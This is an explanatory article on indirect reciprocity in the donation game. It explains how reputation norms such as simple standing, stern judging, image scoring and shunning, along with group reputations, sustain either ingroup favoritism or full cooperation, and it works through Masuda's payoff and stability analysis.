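# Ingroup Favoritism and Full Cooperation as Rival Equilibria of Indirect Reciprocity

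## What are the game, the reputations and the groups?

Indirect reciprocity explains why people help strangers who will never be able to repay them. The helper earns a good reputation, and third parties who learn of it are more willing to help her. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gave the idea a mathematical framework in which the same two people need never meet again. When a population consists of groups, the mechanism can lead to full cooperation, in which people help members of every group, or to ingroup favoritism, in which they help their own group more than others. Models of both outcomes start from the same simple game.

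### The donation game

Two people meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. If b is 3 and c is 1, a donor who helps ends the encounter with −1 and one who refuses ends it with 0, so in a single encounter the donor does better by refusing, whoever the recipient is. Refusing is also better when both players can give to each other at once, and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual refusal is then the only equilibrium.

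Yet a person who is donor once and recipient once nets 2 if everybody helps and 0 if nobody does. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Universal help is Pareto efficient because it yields the largest possible total, so one person could gain more only if someone else got less. Universal refusal is not, since switching to universal help would raise everyone's payoff from 0 to 2.

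Reputation can align what benefits the individual with what benefits everyone. Suppose each person carries a label, good or bad, that all others can see, and everyone except Anna is a discriminator, who as a donor helps recipients labeled good and refuses those labeled bad. In the first round, Anna is the donor and meets a recipient labeled good. If she helps, she loses 1 and observers label her good. In the second round she is the recipient, and the donor sees her good label and helps her, so she gains 3 and ends with 2. If she refuses in the first round, she loses nothing, but observers label her bad, the donor in the second round refuses to help her, and she ends with 0.

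Actual sequences are less regular, since Anna may be donor or recipient three times in a row. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated the long-run value of a good label. It is exactly b when donors are discriminators and observers consider only the donor's latest act and the recipient's label. This is because Anna's label lasts until her next turn as donor, when her new act earns her a new one. She is equally likely to be donor or recipient each time she plays, so on average she is recipient once before then, and her label decides whether she receives b.

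This assumes that donors can see the recipient's label. Geng and colleagues studied artificial agents that learn from their own payoffs. The agents already refuse to help recipients with a bad label and only have to learn how to treat those with a good one. Among these agents, helping recipients with a good label is stable if γq is greater than c/b, where γ is the weight an agent puts on future payoffs relative to present ones and q is the probability of seeing the recipient's label. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is stable if agents who value the future almost as much as the present see the label in a little over a third of encounters.

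Anna's calculation also assumes that other donors act on what they see. If only a share f of them are discriminators and the rest refuse everybody, helping a recipient with a good label costs her 1 and brings back 3f on average, so she gains only if f exceeds one third. A population is evolutionarily stable when rare newcomers who behave differently earn less than the residents. A population of constant refusers is stable because a lone discriminator pays 1 whenever she meets someone with a good label, and nobody ever helps her in return. A population of discriminators is also stable because a lone refuser loses 3 for each 1 he saves. This is bistability, in which both states are stable with the same b and c, and the starting share of discriminators determines which one the population reaches.

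Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, derived the tipping point between discriminators and refusers with errors included. If 2 percent of intended help fails and observers get 2 percent of labels wrong, their formula puts it at about 35 percent discriminators instead of a third. How observers judge acts toward people with a bad label doesn't affect this tipping point, because discriminators and refusers treat such people alike. Newcomers who help everybody can also undo a population of discriminators, and whether they do depends on how observers judge the treatment of people with a bad label.

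### Four norms for handing out labels

A social norm is the rule observers use to give a donor a new label based on the donor's act. Four norms recur in the literature. Under all four, observers label a donor good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing to help one. The norms differ only in how observers label donors who face a bad recipient.

| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Code |
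|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | GBGB |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | GBGG |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | GBBG |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | GBBB |

The codes come from *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012), which lists the four verdicts in the order of the columns, with G for good and B for bad. An asterisk means either letter, so GB\*G covers both simple standing and stern judging. This gives sixteen possible norms, some of them perverse, such as BGBG, under which people earn a good reputation by refusing everyone. Masuda shortens the names to scoring, standing and judging. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) chose the word "stern" in *Stern-Judging* because the norm combines implacable punishment with prompt forgiveness. Every encounter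 offers one move that earns a good reputation and one that earns a bad reputation, and a single good move restores a lost reputation.

Image scoring is the simplest of the four norms. It is called a first-order norm because observers need to know only what the donor did. Simple standing, stern judging and shunning are second-order norms because observers also need to know the recipient's label. A third-order norm also uses the donor's previous label.

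Cooperation is unstable under image scoring. Suppose Anna, a discriminator, meets Ben, who has a bad label. She refuses to help him and saves 1, but observers who follow image scoring call her bad for refusing, so she loses a good label worth 3. If she had helped him, she would have lost 1 but kept the label. People who help everyone therefore earn more than discriminators and replace them. Once most people help regardless of labels, a bad label no longer does any harm, so refusers can spread. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, attribute this failure to observers who do not distinguish a selfish refusal to help a good recipient from a justified refusal to help a bad one.

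Mistakes create the problem even where everyone helps and nobody has a bad label. Nakamura and Masuda let observers assign the wrong label with a small probability and found that, under image scoring, a population of discriminators ends with only half its members labelled good, however rare the mistakes are. A discriminator becomes good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing a bad one, so the donor in effect takes on the recipient's label. Since mistakes flip good and bad labels at the same rate, the population drifts to half good and half bad. *A tale of two defectors* (2003) also finds that, with errors, image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity, whereas a strategy that takes into account why a donor refused can.

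Observers could partly fix this by overlooking some refusals, and Glynatsi and colleagues give the exact rate. If labels are free of error and observers call a refusing donor good with probability 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here, helping and refusing give the donor the same payoff. Nobody then gains or loses by departing from the discriminator's rule, so newcomers who follow other rules can spread by chance, and the population is not evolutionarily stable.

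Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad label whatever she does, so she may as well keep her 1, and people who help everyone have no advantage over discriminators. The weakness of shunning is that donors end up with their recipients' labels, as under image scoring, and after enough rounds half the population has a bad label and goes without help. This happens slowly when mistakes are rare, which is why, as Masuda notes, shunning can support full cooperation if everyone starts out good and the number of rounds is finite. A stable population therefore need not be a cooperative one. Glynatsi and colleagues make the general point that stability depends on how much better a donor's reputation is after helping than after refusing, which leaves open how many people have a good reputation.

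Simple standing and stern judging avoid both problems. If Ben is wrongly labeled bad, a discriminator who refuses to help him still gets a good label, so the mistake doesn't spread to others. Ben can regain a good label the next time he is a donor.

### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, searched for every norm with this sort of robustness. They let observers also consider the donor's own earlier label, which gives 256 ways of judging, and combined each with the 16 possible ways of acting on the two labels. Eight of these 4,096 combinations proved crucial to indirect reciprocity and are known as the leading eight. Under all eight, observers judge it good to help good people, bad to refuse them, and good to refuse bad people, because that refusal works as a sanction. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, studied why these norms keep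 cooperation high even when donors fail to carry out intended help and observers misreport what happened. They concluded that successful norms are nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. "Apologetic" and "forgiving" mean that people with a bad label can recover a good one by helping someone good.

The eight differ only in whether a good donor who helps a bad recipient keeps her good label, and in how two people with bad labels should treat each other. Among them, only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's earlier label, which is one reason models with groups use them so often. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight, because under both a donor loses her good label by refusing to help a bad recipient.

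How much error can the two simple norms bear? Earlier work had mostly treated errors as vanishingly rare. Glynatsi and colleagues allow for any rate of three kinds of error. Observers assign the opposite of the intended label with probability μ, a donor who means to help fails to do so with probability e, and observers mistake a refusal for help with probability d. Under both simple standing and stern judging, a population of discriminators is evolutionarily stable exactly when

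b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

Without errors this reduces to b > c. If all three error rates are 10 percent, b has to exceed about 1.54 times c, which b = 3 and c = 1 easily satisfy. If labelling errors are the only ones, stability at these values lasts until observers get a third of labels wrong. It is surprising that the two norms share a threshold, because stern judging has usually done better in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it does better because people who deviate from the discriminator's rule lose more, on average, under stern judging than under simple standing.

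### Groups, and who knows what about whom

So far everyone has belonged to one population and had one label that all agree on, but groups change both. The first new quantity is the within-group share r, the probability that donor and recipient belong to the same group. Masuda writes it as r-in, and Nakamura and Masuda write it as θ. At r = 0.8, four in five encounters are between members of the same group. If a population had ten groups of equal size and people met at random, r would be 0.1. In that population, a value above 0.1 means that people seek out their own group or happen to meet its members more often.

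Social psychologists have found that people see the members of other groups as more alike than they are, an effect called outgroup homogeneity. Masuda builds this into the game by giving each group a group reputation, a single good or bad label that outsiders go by, alongside the personal reputation that each member has within the group. If Anna, a Red, is the donor and Ben, a Blue, is the recipient, she doesn't know Ben's own record and goes by the label of the Blues. Afterwards, her fellow Reds update her personal label, and outsiders update the label of the Reds. If the recipient is another Red, Anna goes by that person's personal label. Outsiders don't know that personal label, so they leave the label of the Reds unchanged.

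One act toward an outsider can therefore affect both Anna and her group, and her own group may judge it by a different norm than the outsider's group does. The Reds may also judge her treatment of a Blue differently from her treatment of a Red. Judging the same act differently depending on the groups of the people involved is called a double standard.

The other distinction is between public and private reputations. A reputation is public if everyone holds the same opinion of a given person, and private if observers form their own opinions, which can differ. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public reputations, and so do Glynatsi and colleagues, who concede that this is a strong idealization. It fits best where a central authority makes all the assessments, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. Private reputations allow a new kind of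 misunderstanding. For example, Anna thinks Ben is bad and refuses to help him. Carla thinks Ben is good, so when she sees Anna refuse him, she calls Anna bad. Anna considers her refusal justified, but Carla considers it selfish. The confusion that ruins image scoring therefore returns even when both women apply stern judging. Nakamura and Masuda show that a population of discriminators is unstable in the limiting case where every person judges independently.

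Their main model lies between the two extremes. One observer in each group gives the rest of the group a label for every person in the population, and observers in different groups make mistakes independently. Members of a group therefore always agree with one another but can disagree with other groups. Unlike in Masuda's model, Ben has a personal reputation among the Reds as well as among the Blues, and it can be good in one group and bad in the other.

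## How can one reputation system yield ingroup favoritism and another full cooperation?

When Anna, a Red, refuses to help a Blue, the other Reds may or may not think worse of her. Masuda showed that their reaction strongly affects whether a population sustains ingroup favoritism or full cooperation. The 2012 model allows observers inside and outside the donor's group to judge differently, and it covers every combination of second-order norms they could use. Some combinations make full cooperation stable and others make favoritism stable, but none does both.

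### One act, several judges

The population has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large, so one person with unusual habits cannot change her group's reputation. Up to three norms can apply to what a donor does.

| Norm | Who judges | What they judge | Which label they update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home norm (s-ii) | members of the donor's group | her treatment of a fellow member | her personal label |
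| Border norm (s-io) | members of the donor's group | her treatment of an outsider | her personal label |
| Outside norm (s-oo) | people in other groups | her treatment of an outsider | her group's label |

The symbols in brackets are Masuda's. The border and outside norms both apply when Anna meets Ben, a Blue, and only the home norm applies when she meets another Red. A Blue observer knows Ben's own record but, in Masuda's model, ignores it because Anna could not have known it when she chose.

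Each of the three norms can be any of the sixteen second-order norms, which gives 4,096 combinations, and the whole population shares one combination. Donors can also treat insiders and outsiders differently. Toward each group they can help everybody, help nobody, help only those with a good label (as discriminators do), or help only those with a bad label. That gives sixteen action rules, and 65,536 ways to pair an action rule with a norm combination. Observers assign the wrong label with a small probability ε. Without such errors, everyone might have a good label, and discriminators would then act the same as donors who help everybody.

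### How many groups have a good label

Let g be the share of groups with a good label in the long run. Let x be the probability that outsiders label a group good after one of its members has dealt with someone from a good group, and y the same probability after a member has dealt with someone from a bad group. Then

g = r·g + (1 − r)·[g·x + (1 − g)·y].

With probability r the donor meets a fellow member, and her group keeps whatever label it had. Otherwise she meets an outsider, whose group is good with probability g and bad with probability 1 − g. Subtracting r·g from both sides and dividing by 1 − r leaves g = g·x + (1 − g)·y, so

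g = y / (1 − x + y).

The within-group share affects how often outsiders update a group's label, but not how many groups end up with a good one.

Now suppose donors are discriminators toward outsiders. A donor who meets someone from a good group helps, and outsiders approve under all four familiar norms, so x = 1 − ε. A donor who meets someone from a bad group refuses, and the norms differ on whether outsiders approve.

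- Under simple standing or stern judging, outsiders excuse the refusal, so y = 1 − ε. The formula gives g = (1 − ε) / (ε + 1 − ε) = 1 − ε, and nearly all groups are good.
- Under image scoring or shunning, outsiders condemn the refusal, so y = ε. The formula gives g = ε / (ε + ε) = 1/2, and half of the groups are bad.

If observers err 1 percent of the time, 99 percent of groups are good when outsiders excuse the refusal and 50 percent are good when they condemn it. When outsiders condemn it, cutting the error rate to one in a million would still leave half of the groups bad, because groups take on each other's labels, just as individuals do in an undivided population. The share of good groups falls gradually, so if every group starts out good and observers err 1 percent of the time, about 57 percent are still good after each label has been updated a hundred times.

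Full cooperation and partial favoritism therefore differ in whether refusing to help a bad group is excused. Donors follow the same action rule in both cases, but they help outsiders almost always under full cooperation and half of the time under partial favoritism.

### How many people have a good label

The equation for persons has one part for dealings at home and one for dealings with outsiders. Let p be the share of people with a good personal label. Let u and v be the probabilities that fellow members label a donor good after she has dealt with a good or a bad fellow member, and let m and n be the same probabilities after she has dealt with someone from a good or a bad group. Then

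p = r·[p·u + (1 − p)·v] + (1 − r)·[g·m + (1 − g)·n],

which gives

p = [r·v + (1 − r)·(g·m + (1 − g)·n)] / (1 − r·u + r·v).

The group equation determines g, so personal labels have no effect on it, but a group's reputation does affect the personal labels of its members' trading partners. If simple standing applies to discriminators both within and between groups, u, v, m, n and p all equal 1 − ε.

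Shunning also does less damage in a divided population, because a Red who has picked up a bad label by meeting a bad Red can earn a good one the next time she deals with an outsider. By the formula, shunning as the home norm leaves half the people with a bad label in an undivided population, where r = 1. With r = 0.8, a 1 percent error rate and simple standing as the norm between groups, about 95 percent have a good label, even with shunning still the home norm.

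Conversely, interactions between groups can reduce cooperation within them. Suppose the home norm is simple standing, the border norm is shunning, and outsiders use image scoring, so that half of all groups are bad. A Red who meets someone from a bad group then loses her good label whatever she does. When errors are rare, the share of people with a good label is (1 + r)/2, or 90 percent at r = 0.8, and the other 10 percent get no help from their own group.

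### What the search found

Masuda tested every pair of action rule and norm combination against a single newcomer following any of the other fifteen action rules. Universal refusal is stable under all 4,096 norm combinations and gives everyone a payoff of zero. Excluding mirror images, in which "good" and "bad" swap meanings, 588 pairs are stable and give people a positive payoff. All 588 require r times b to exceed c. Each norm combination supports at most one stable action rule with a positive payoff, so full cooperation and favoritism never occur under the same norms.

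A population that is safe from single newcomers may still be vulnerable to a whole group that changes its behavior. Suppose everyone practices full cooperation and outsiders regard any treatment of an outsider as good. A group that helps only its own members would then keep its good label and receive as much outside help as other groups while giving less help itself. A single Red who tried this would fare worse, since the other Reds would label her bad under a strict border norm. A group avoids this penalty if all its members help each other regardless of labels.

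Masuda therefore added deviant groups that keep the population's norms but follow a different action rule. He considered only rules that single newcomers could spread inside a group if r times b were smaller than c. Of the 588 pairs, 440 also withstand these groups, and in 270 of them people always receive help from their own group when errors are rare. In the other 170, some people go without help from their own group, as in the example with shunning at the border. People do not help outsiders more than insiders in any of the 440 pairs.

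In all 270 pairs, donors are discriminators toward fellow members, and the home norm is simple standing, stern judging or shunning. These three are interchangeable, so the outcomes differ because of how donors treat outsiders and because of the border and outside norms.

| Outcome | Help for outsiders | Border norm | Outside norm | Good groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | always | simple standing, stern judging or shunning | simple standing or stern judging | all | 18 |
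| Partial ingroup favoritism | half of the time | simple standing or stern judging | image scoring or shunning | half | 12 |
| Perfect ingroup favoritism | never | norms under which helping outsiders brings no better label | any of the sixteen | all, half or none | 240 |

### Full cooperation and the group's name

It is not obvious why Anna, a Red, would help a Blue under full cooperation. Helping lowers her payoff by c, and a good label for the Reds mostly benefits other Reds. In an infinite group, the chance that she will be the next Red to need an outsider's help is zero, so the group's label alone gives her no reason to help.

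In the model from *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024), an observer watches one random member of a group and applies the verdict to everyone in it. Donors may use these group labels to decide how to treat insiders as well as outsiders. When discriminators rely on group labels alone under stern judging, refusers can invade them, and universal refusal is the only stable outcome. Helping is unlikely to improve how the helper is treated, because observers probably based the group's label on someone else.

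Masuda's model avoids this collapse because people inside a group still know each other personally. Under the border norm, if Anna refuses a Blue from a good group, the other Reds label her bad and refuse her when she next needs help. Under the outside norm, a group that refuses outsiders loses their help. Full cooperation needs both norms to be strict. If only the border norm were strict, deviant groups would prosper, and if only the outside norm were strict, Anna would have no reason to help.

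Anna's refusal to help a Blue harms no Red directly, but Masuda explains the Reds' concern by the damage she does to their collective reputation. This shows why the Reds would care as a group, but not why an individual Red would watch Anna if doing so lowered that Red's own payoff, because observers in the model neither lose nor gain anything by judging.

Under shunning, a Red who meets someone from a bad group gets a bad label whatever she does. This is harmless as a border norm here, because nearly all groups are good and such meetings are rare, but as an outside norm it makes half of the groups bad. Under partial favoritism, the Reds also blame Anna for refusing to help a good group but excuse her for refusing a bad one. Outsiders do not excuse her, so the Reds lose their good label for a justified refusal. The Reds and the Blues then help each other only when chance has left the recipient's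 group with a good label, although no donor prefers her own group.

### Favoritism without hostility

Under perfect favoritism, donors refuse all outsiders, including those from good groups. Two conditions on the border norm keep this behavior stable. Helping an outsider must never earn a better personal label than refusing one, or donors would benefit from helping outsiders to improve their labels. Refusing must also earn a good label when the donor faces the kind of group she usually meets, or members would lose their good labels and stop receiving help from their own group.

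Four border norms meet both conditions regardless of what outsiders think. Masuda's code for them is \*G\*G, meaning that fellow members always approve of refusing an outsider. Under one of the four, BGBG, the Reds condemn Anna for helping a Blue, which amounts to enforced loyalty. Under another, GGGG, the Reds approve of whatever she does to outsiders. Favoritism can therefore arise when the Reds watch closely how members treat each other but are indifferent to how they treat Blues. The model does not require the Reds to dislike the Blues or believe they are bad.

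The outside norm determines how many groups have a good label, but donors ignore those labels. If outsiders use stern judging, a group becomes bad when its member refuses a good group and good when its member refuses a bad one, so half of the groups are good. If outsiders use image scoring, nearly all groups are bad. If they approve of every refusal, nearly all are good. The Reds never help a Blue in any of these populations, so a group can have a good reputation among outsiders and still get no help from them. Outsiders' disapproval also has no effect as long as Anna's own group excuses her.

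Nakamura and Masuda attribute this favoritism to a double standard, under which Anna gets a bad label for refusing a good Red but a good label for refusing a good Blue. If someone persuades a few Reds to help Blues from good groups, each of those Reds loses c, gains no standing among the Reds, and receives nothing extra from the Blues, who still refuse all outsiders. Masuda concludes that urging people to become discriminators toward outsiders is futile unless the norms change too, both at the border and outside.

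Perfect favoritism accounts for 240 of the 270 pairs, but that share isn't its probability. Many of the pairs differ only in their verdicts on acts that hardly ever happen, such as helping an outsider in a population where nobody does. Masuda's analysis is also static. It identifies which populations would last once they exist, but Masuda acknowledges that it doesn't explain how they emerge or which is more probable.

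### What if observers use one norm throughout?

So far observers could use a different norm for each of the three judgments. Masuda also asked which of the 270 pairs remain if some of these norms must be the same.

If members judge a donor's treatment of insiders and outsiders by the same norm, perfect favoritism disappears. Members must condemn refusing a good insider, so they must also condemn refusing someone from a good group. Partial favoritism remains possible, because outsiders may still judge the group by image scoring or shunning. If instead the border and outside norms must match while the home norm is free, partial favoritism disappears, because it requires members to excuse refusing a bad group and outsiders to condemn it. Perfect favoritism remains possible, since insiders and outsiders can agree that refusing outsiders is fine.

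If the home, border and outside norms must all be the same, only full cooperation survives, and the shared norm is simple standing or stern judging. Image scoring cannot stabilize help at home. Under simple standing and stern judging, refusing to help a good group earns a bad reputation, so a population that refuses all outsiders would punish its own members for about half of their refusals. Under shunning, it would punish them for every refusal. These punishments rule out perfect favoritism, and partial favoritism requires the border and outside norms to differ.

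The 270 pairs include only populations in which people always receive help within their own group. Among the other 170, using shunning for all three judgments is also stable when r is below one half and r times b exceeds c. Half of the people and half of the groups then have a bad label, and donors help insiders and outsiders alike half of the time. A uniform norm therefore rules out favoritism in every stable case, but it does not guarantee that everybody gets help.

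The result also holds in a variant of the model where outsiders update a group's label even after two of its members interact. Masuda found 324 stable pairs with full cooperation within groups, compared with 270 in the original model. Requiring the same norm for all three judgments again left only full cooperation, under either simple standing or stern judging.

Using the same norm within and between groups is sufficient for full cooperation, but not necessary. Only two of the 18 pairs of norms that sustain full cooperation use the same norm for both. The others mix simple standing and stern judging, or use shunning for the donor's own group. All these norms condemn refusing to help a good recipient, and the norm for outsiders must also excuse refusing to help a bad one. A single norm works because the one people need within their own group happens to have the properties they need for outsiders.

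A later search without group labels supports the same conclusion. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) studied a population with a 90 percent majority and a 10 percent minority, in which everyone has a public personal label. Observers use one norm for acts within a group and one for acts across groups, and each group has its own action rule. Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of these norms and rules. They measured cooperation by how often donors help, and fairness by the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. Cooperation and fairness were both highest when observers judged each kind of act by simple standing or stern judging, and the norms for the two kinds of act could differ.

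Smit and Santos also found that average cooperation stays high when observers judge acts between groups by a different norm, even image scoring, as long as they judge acts within groups by simple standing or stern judging. This is a weak test of help between groups, because people in their population meet at random and 82 percent of encounters are between members of the same group. If help between groups disappeared completely, average cooperation would fall by at most 18 percentage points.

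Their model, unlike Masuda's, can show what happens when the two groups behave differently. No combination is stable if one group ignores group membership while the other discriminates by it. If the majority refuses to help anyone, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can keep cooperating if the minority does the same.

### Policing one's own and fear of retaliation

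Political scientists had already found a role for judgment by one's own group. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, Fearon and Laitin (1996) observed that peaceful relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence. They asked how societies keep disputes between individuals from growing into conflicts between groups, and their game has two kinds of equilibrium that prevent this escalation.

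In an in-group policing equilibrium, people overlook wrongs by members of the other group because they expect the culprit's own group to identify and punish him. In a spiral equilibrium, people cooperate because they fear that any dispute would spread rapidly beyond the two people involved. Fearon and Laitin give a range of examples suggesting that both occur.

Masuda's full cooperation combines in-group policing with retaliation against a group for one member's act. The border norm is a form of in-group policing, since the Reds refuse to help a Red who wronged a Blue. But outsiders also label the Reds bad and refuse to help the next Red they meet, whoever that is, whereas in Fearon and Laitin's policing equilibrium they overlook the wrong. How this retaliation unfolds depends on how outsiders judge the retaliators.

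Under simple standing or stern judging, the Blues keep their good reputation when one of them refuses to help a Red from a group with a bad reputation. The retaliation stops as soon as another Red does the right thing toward an outsider. Under image scoring or shunning, retaliating gives the Blues a bad reputation, and other groups that then refuse to help them get one too. Half of all groups end up with bad reputations this way, which is Masuda's partial favoritism. This outcome resembles a spiral of retaliation that has actually occurred, whereas in Fearon and Laitin's equilibrium the prospect of such a spiral prevents it.

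The two models also differ in whether fear of retaliation can deter Anna. In Masuda's infinite groups, the retaliation falls on other Reds, so only her own group's judgment can deter her. Where groups are small enough for retaliation to reach the person who caused it, fear could restrain her directly.

In-group policing works only if the culprit's group learns of the wrong. Masuda assumes that every member learns of it at once. Larson (2016) instead models how information spreads from person to person through networks within each group. Groups can enforce cooperation with each other in this model too, but certain ties between groups make peace strictly less likely.

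### Would people rely on group labels?

Masuda suggests that people judge outsiders by group labels to save the effort of remembering individuals. Testing this would require competition between people who use group labels and people who learn individual records. Kawakatsu and colleagues later modeled this competition in a population of two equal groups. Discriminators can check a recipient's own record, with a deduction from their payoff, or use the recipient's group label with no deduction. They gradually shift toward whichever method gives them the higher payoff.

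Reliance on group labels grows when the fee for consulting individual records is high, when errors are common and when b is small relative to c. It can also persist after these conditions change. With b = 3, c = 1, errors of 2 percent and all information public, a population that starts out using group labels still does so in about 85 percent of its decisions when the fee has fallen to 0.35. Below that fee, the population stops using labels entirely. A population that started with individual records would have kept using them at the same fees. These results support Masuda's assumption for large societies, where it is hard to learn about individual strangers. But if people apply group labels to their own group, donors who rely on labels can displace those who consult individual records, and people who refuse everybody can then displace the label users.

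Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, reached a more favorable conclusion with a different kind of stereotype. They point out that models such as Masuda's assign people to groups in advance, whereas real stereotypes may follow from how people behave. In their model, newcomers sometimes ignore a recipient's own label and go by the average reputation of people who follow the prevailing action rule. The number of stable cooperative pairs of norm and action rule rises from 25 without stereotyping to 60, including the original 25, when newcomers always stereotype.

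Much of the contrast comes from who uses the stereotype. In the model by Wei and colleagues, only rare newcomers use it, while established members respond to individual records. A person's conduct therefore still determines how almost everyone treats her, as it does within a group in Masuda's model. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, the established population uses the stereotype, which removes the reward for behaving well.

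## Why does ingroup favoritism last when everyone would earn more under full cooperation?

Under full cooperation, a person who is donor once and recipient once pays c, receives b and earns b − c. Under perfect favoritism she gives and receives help only when she meets a fellow member, which happens with probability r, so she earns (b − c)r. Under partial favoritism she also gives and receives help in half of her encounters with outsiders, which gives (b − c)(1 + r)/2. These are Masuda's payoffs when errors are very rare. With b = 3 and c = 1 they come to:

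| Outcome | Payoff | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | b − c | 2 | 2 |
| Partial ingroup favoritism | (b − c)(1 + r)/2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Perfect ingroup favoritism | (b − c)r | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Both kinds of favoritism are Pareto inefficient, since everyone would earn more under full cooperation. The loss grows as people meet outsiders more often. Under perfect favoritism, people lose 40 percent of their possible earnings at r = 0.6 but only 10 percent at r = 0.9.

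### Opening up alone

Suppose Anna, a Red in a population with perfect favoritism, starts to help every outsider she meets. At r = 0.6, two in five of her recipients are outsiders, and helping them lowers her payoff from 1.2 to 0.8 if the other Reds still help her. She gets nothing back from the Blues, because they refuse to help outsiders whatever label the Reds have. She could not change that label for long anyway, since the next Red to deal with an outsider replaces it.

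Her payoff falls much further if the Reds label her bad for helping outsiders. She then has a bad label 40 percent of the time, and fellow Reds refuse to help her whenever she has one. She meets a Red donor in 60 percent of her turns as recipient and gets help in 60 percent of those, or 36 percent of all her turns as recipient, which is worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. Helping everyone costs her 1, so she ends with 0.08.

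Anna could reduce her loss by helping only outsiders whose group has a good label. If half of the groups have one, she helps half as many outsiders, so she gives up an extra 0.2 instead of 0.4 and earns 1.0, provided the other Reds don't object.

The Reds also don't gain if they all start helping outsiders together. If they help every outsider and still always help each other, each of them earns 0.8, the same as Anna alone. Outsiders may come to see them as good, but donors in other groups don't act on that. The Reds earn less if they still label each other bad for helping outsiders and refuse to help members with a bad label. With simple standing as the norm within the group, 60 percent of them have a good label and the average payoff is 0.32.

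These groups keep the population's norms, but Masuda also considered groups that bring their own, as when people from a different stable culture move in. Of the 588 pairs of action rule and norms that resist single newcomers, 140 also resist such groups, except nearly identical ones whose norms differ only in how members judge each other. Perfect favoritism accounts for 128 of the 140, partial favoritism for four and full cooperation for eight. A fully cooperative group that moves in among closed groups cannot displace them by example, because its members help outsiders who have a good label and get no help in return.

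### How often people must meet their own group

People who help more cannot invade perfect favoritism, but people who help less could still invade either favoritism or full cooperation. Comparing a resident's payoff with that of a lone newcomer who refuses everybody shows when they can.

Under full cooperation, the newcomer's fellow members label her bad and stop helping her. Outsiders go by her group's label, which one person cannot spoil, and they keep helping her. She pays nothing and receives b whenever the donor is an outsider, so she earns b(1 − r). A resident earns b − c and does better when

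b − c > b(1 − r), which means b·r > c.

Under perfect favoritism, nobody gets help from outsiders, including the newcomer. Her fellow members label her bad when she refuses one of them and good when she refuses an outsider, so she has a good label with probability 1 − r. That label brings her help only when the donor is a fellow member, so she earns b·r(1 − r). A resident earns (b − c)r. As before, the resident earns more only if b·r exceeds c.

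| Payoff with b = 3, c = 1 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation, resident | 2 | 2 |
| Full cooperation, lone refuser | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Perfect favoritism, resident | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Perfect favoritism, lone refuser | 0.72 | 0.63 |

At r = 0.3, b·r is 0.9, which is less than c, and refusers earn slightly more than residents under both outcomes. A population too mixed to sustain full cooperation therefore can't sustain favoritism either. If b rises to 4, b·r becomes 1.2 and both outcomes are stable again. In this model, the ratio of benefit to cost determines whether people can sustain help at all, but not whether they end up with full cooperation or favoritism.

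The thresholds agree because a personal label has the same value in both populations. A good label is worth b in an undivided population, but here it is worth b·r, or 1.8 at r = 0.6, because only fellow members read personal labels. A donor who must help to keep her good label compares that value with c, whether the recipient is a Red or a Blue. If Anna helped only Reds under full cooperation, she would save 0.4 by refusing outsiders but lose 0.72 by having a bad label 40 percent of the time, so her payoff would fall from 2 to 1.68.

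Masuda notes that r plays the same role here as the probability of seeing a recipient's reputation does in models without groups. Group labels therefore do not let indirect reciprocity work in larger populations, unless competition between groups removes the groups that refusers have taken over. In three of the twelve cases of partial favoritism, r must also exceed one half or about 0.41. Otherwise a group whose members help outsiders but not each other could do better than the residents.

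One threshold covers almost every case in this model, but that is not a general law. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studies public goods games, in which several people can contribute to a pot that grows by a factor R before they share it. In these games, lower returns leave fewer cooperative pairs of norm and strategy stable, with 250 at R = 1.5, 128 at R = 1.1 and 24 at R = 1.02.

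### A dilemma for people and a coordination problem for groups

Ingroup favoritism has features of both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both helped. In a coordination problem, each player does best by doing what the others do, so everyone can be stuck in the worse of two arrangements.

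If the Reds approve of whatever a member does to outsiders, each Red faces a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to help a Blue. Refusing saves her c and she loses nothing by it, however the Blues behave. If all groups agreed to help each other's members but kept these lax norms, everyone would earn 2. Anna could then earn 2.4 by refusing to help outsiders while they went on helping her. Every other member of every group could do the same, so the agreement would unravel.

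Groups that can rely on their members face a coordination problem instead, if outsiders judge them by simple standing or stern judging. A closed group earns 1.2 per member whether the other groups are closed or open, because open groups label it bad and refuse to help it. An open group earns 2 per member among open groups but at most 1.0 among closed ones. A closed group therefore loses by opening up first, but gains by opening up once the others have.

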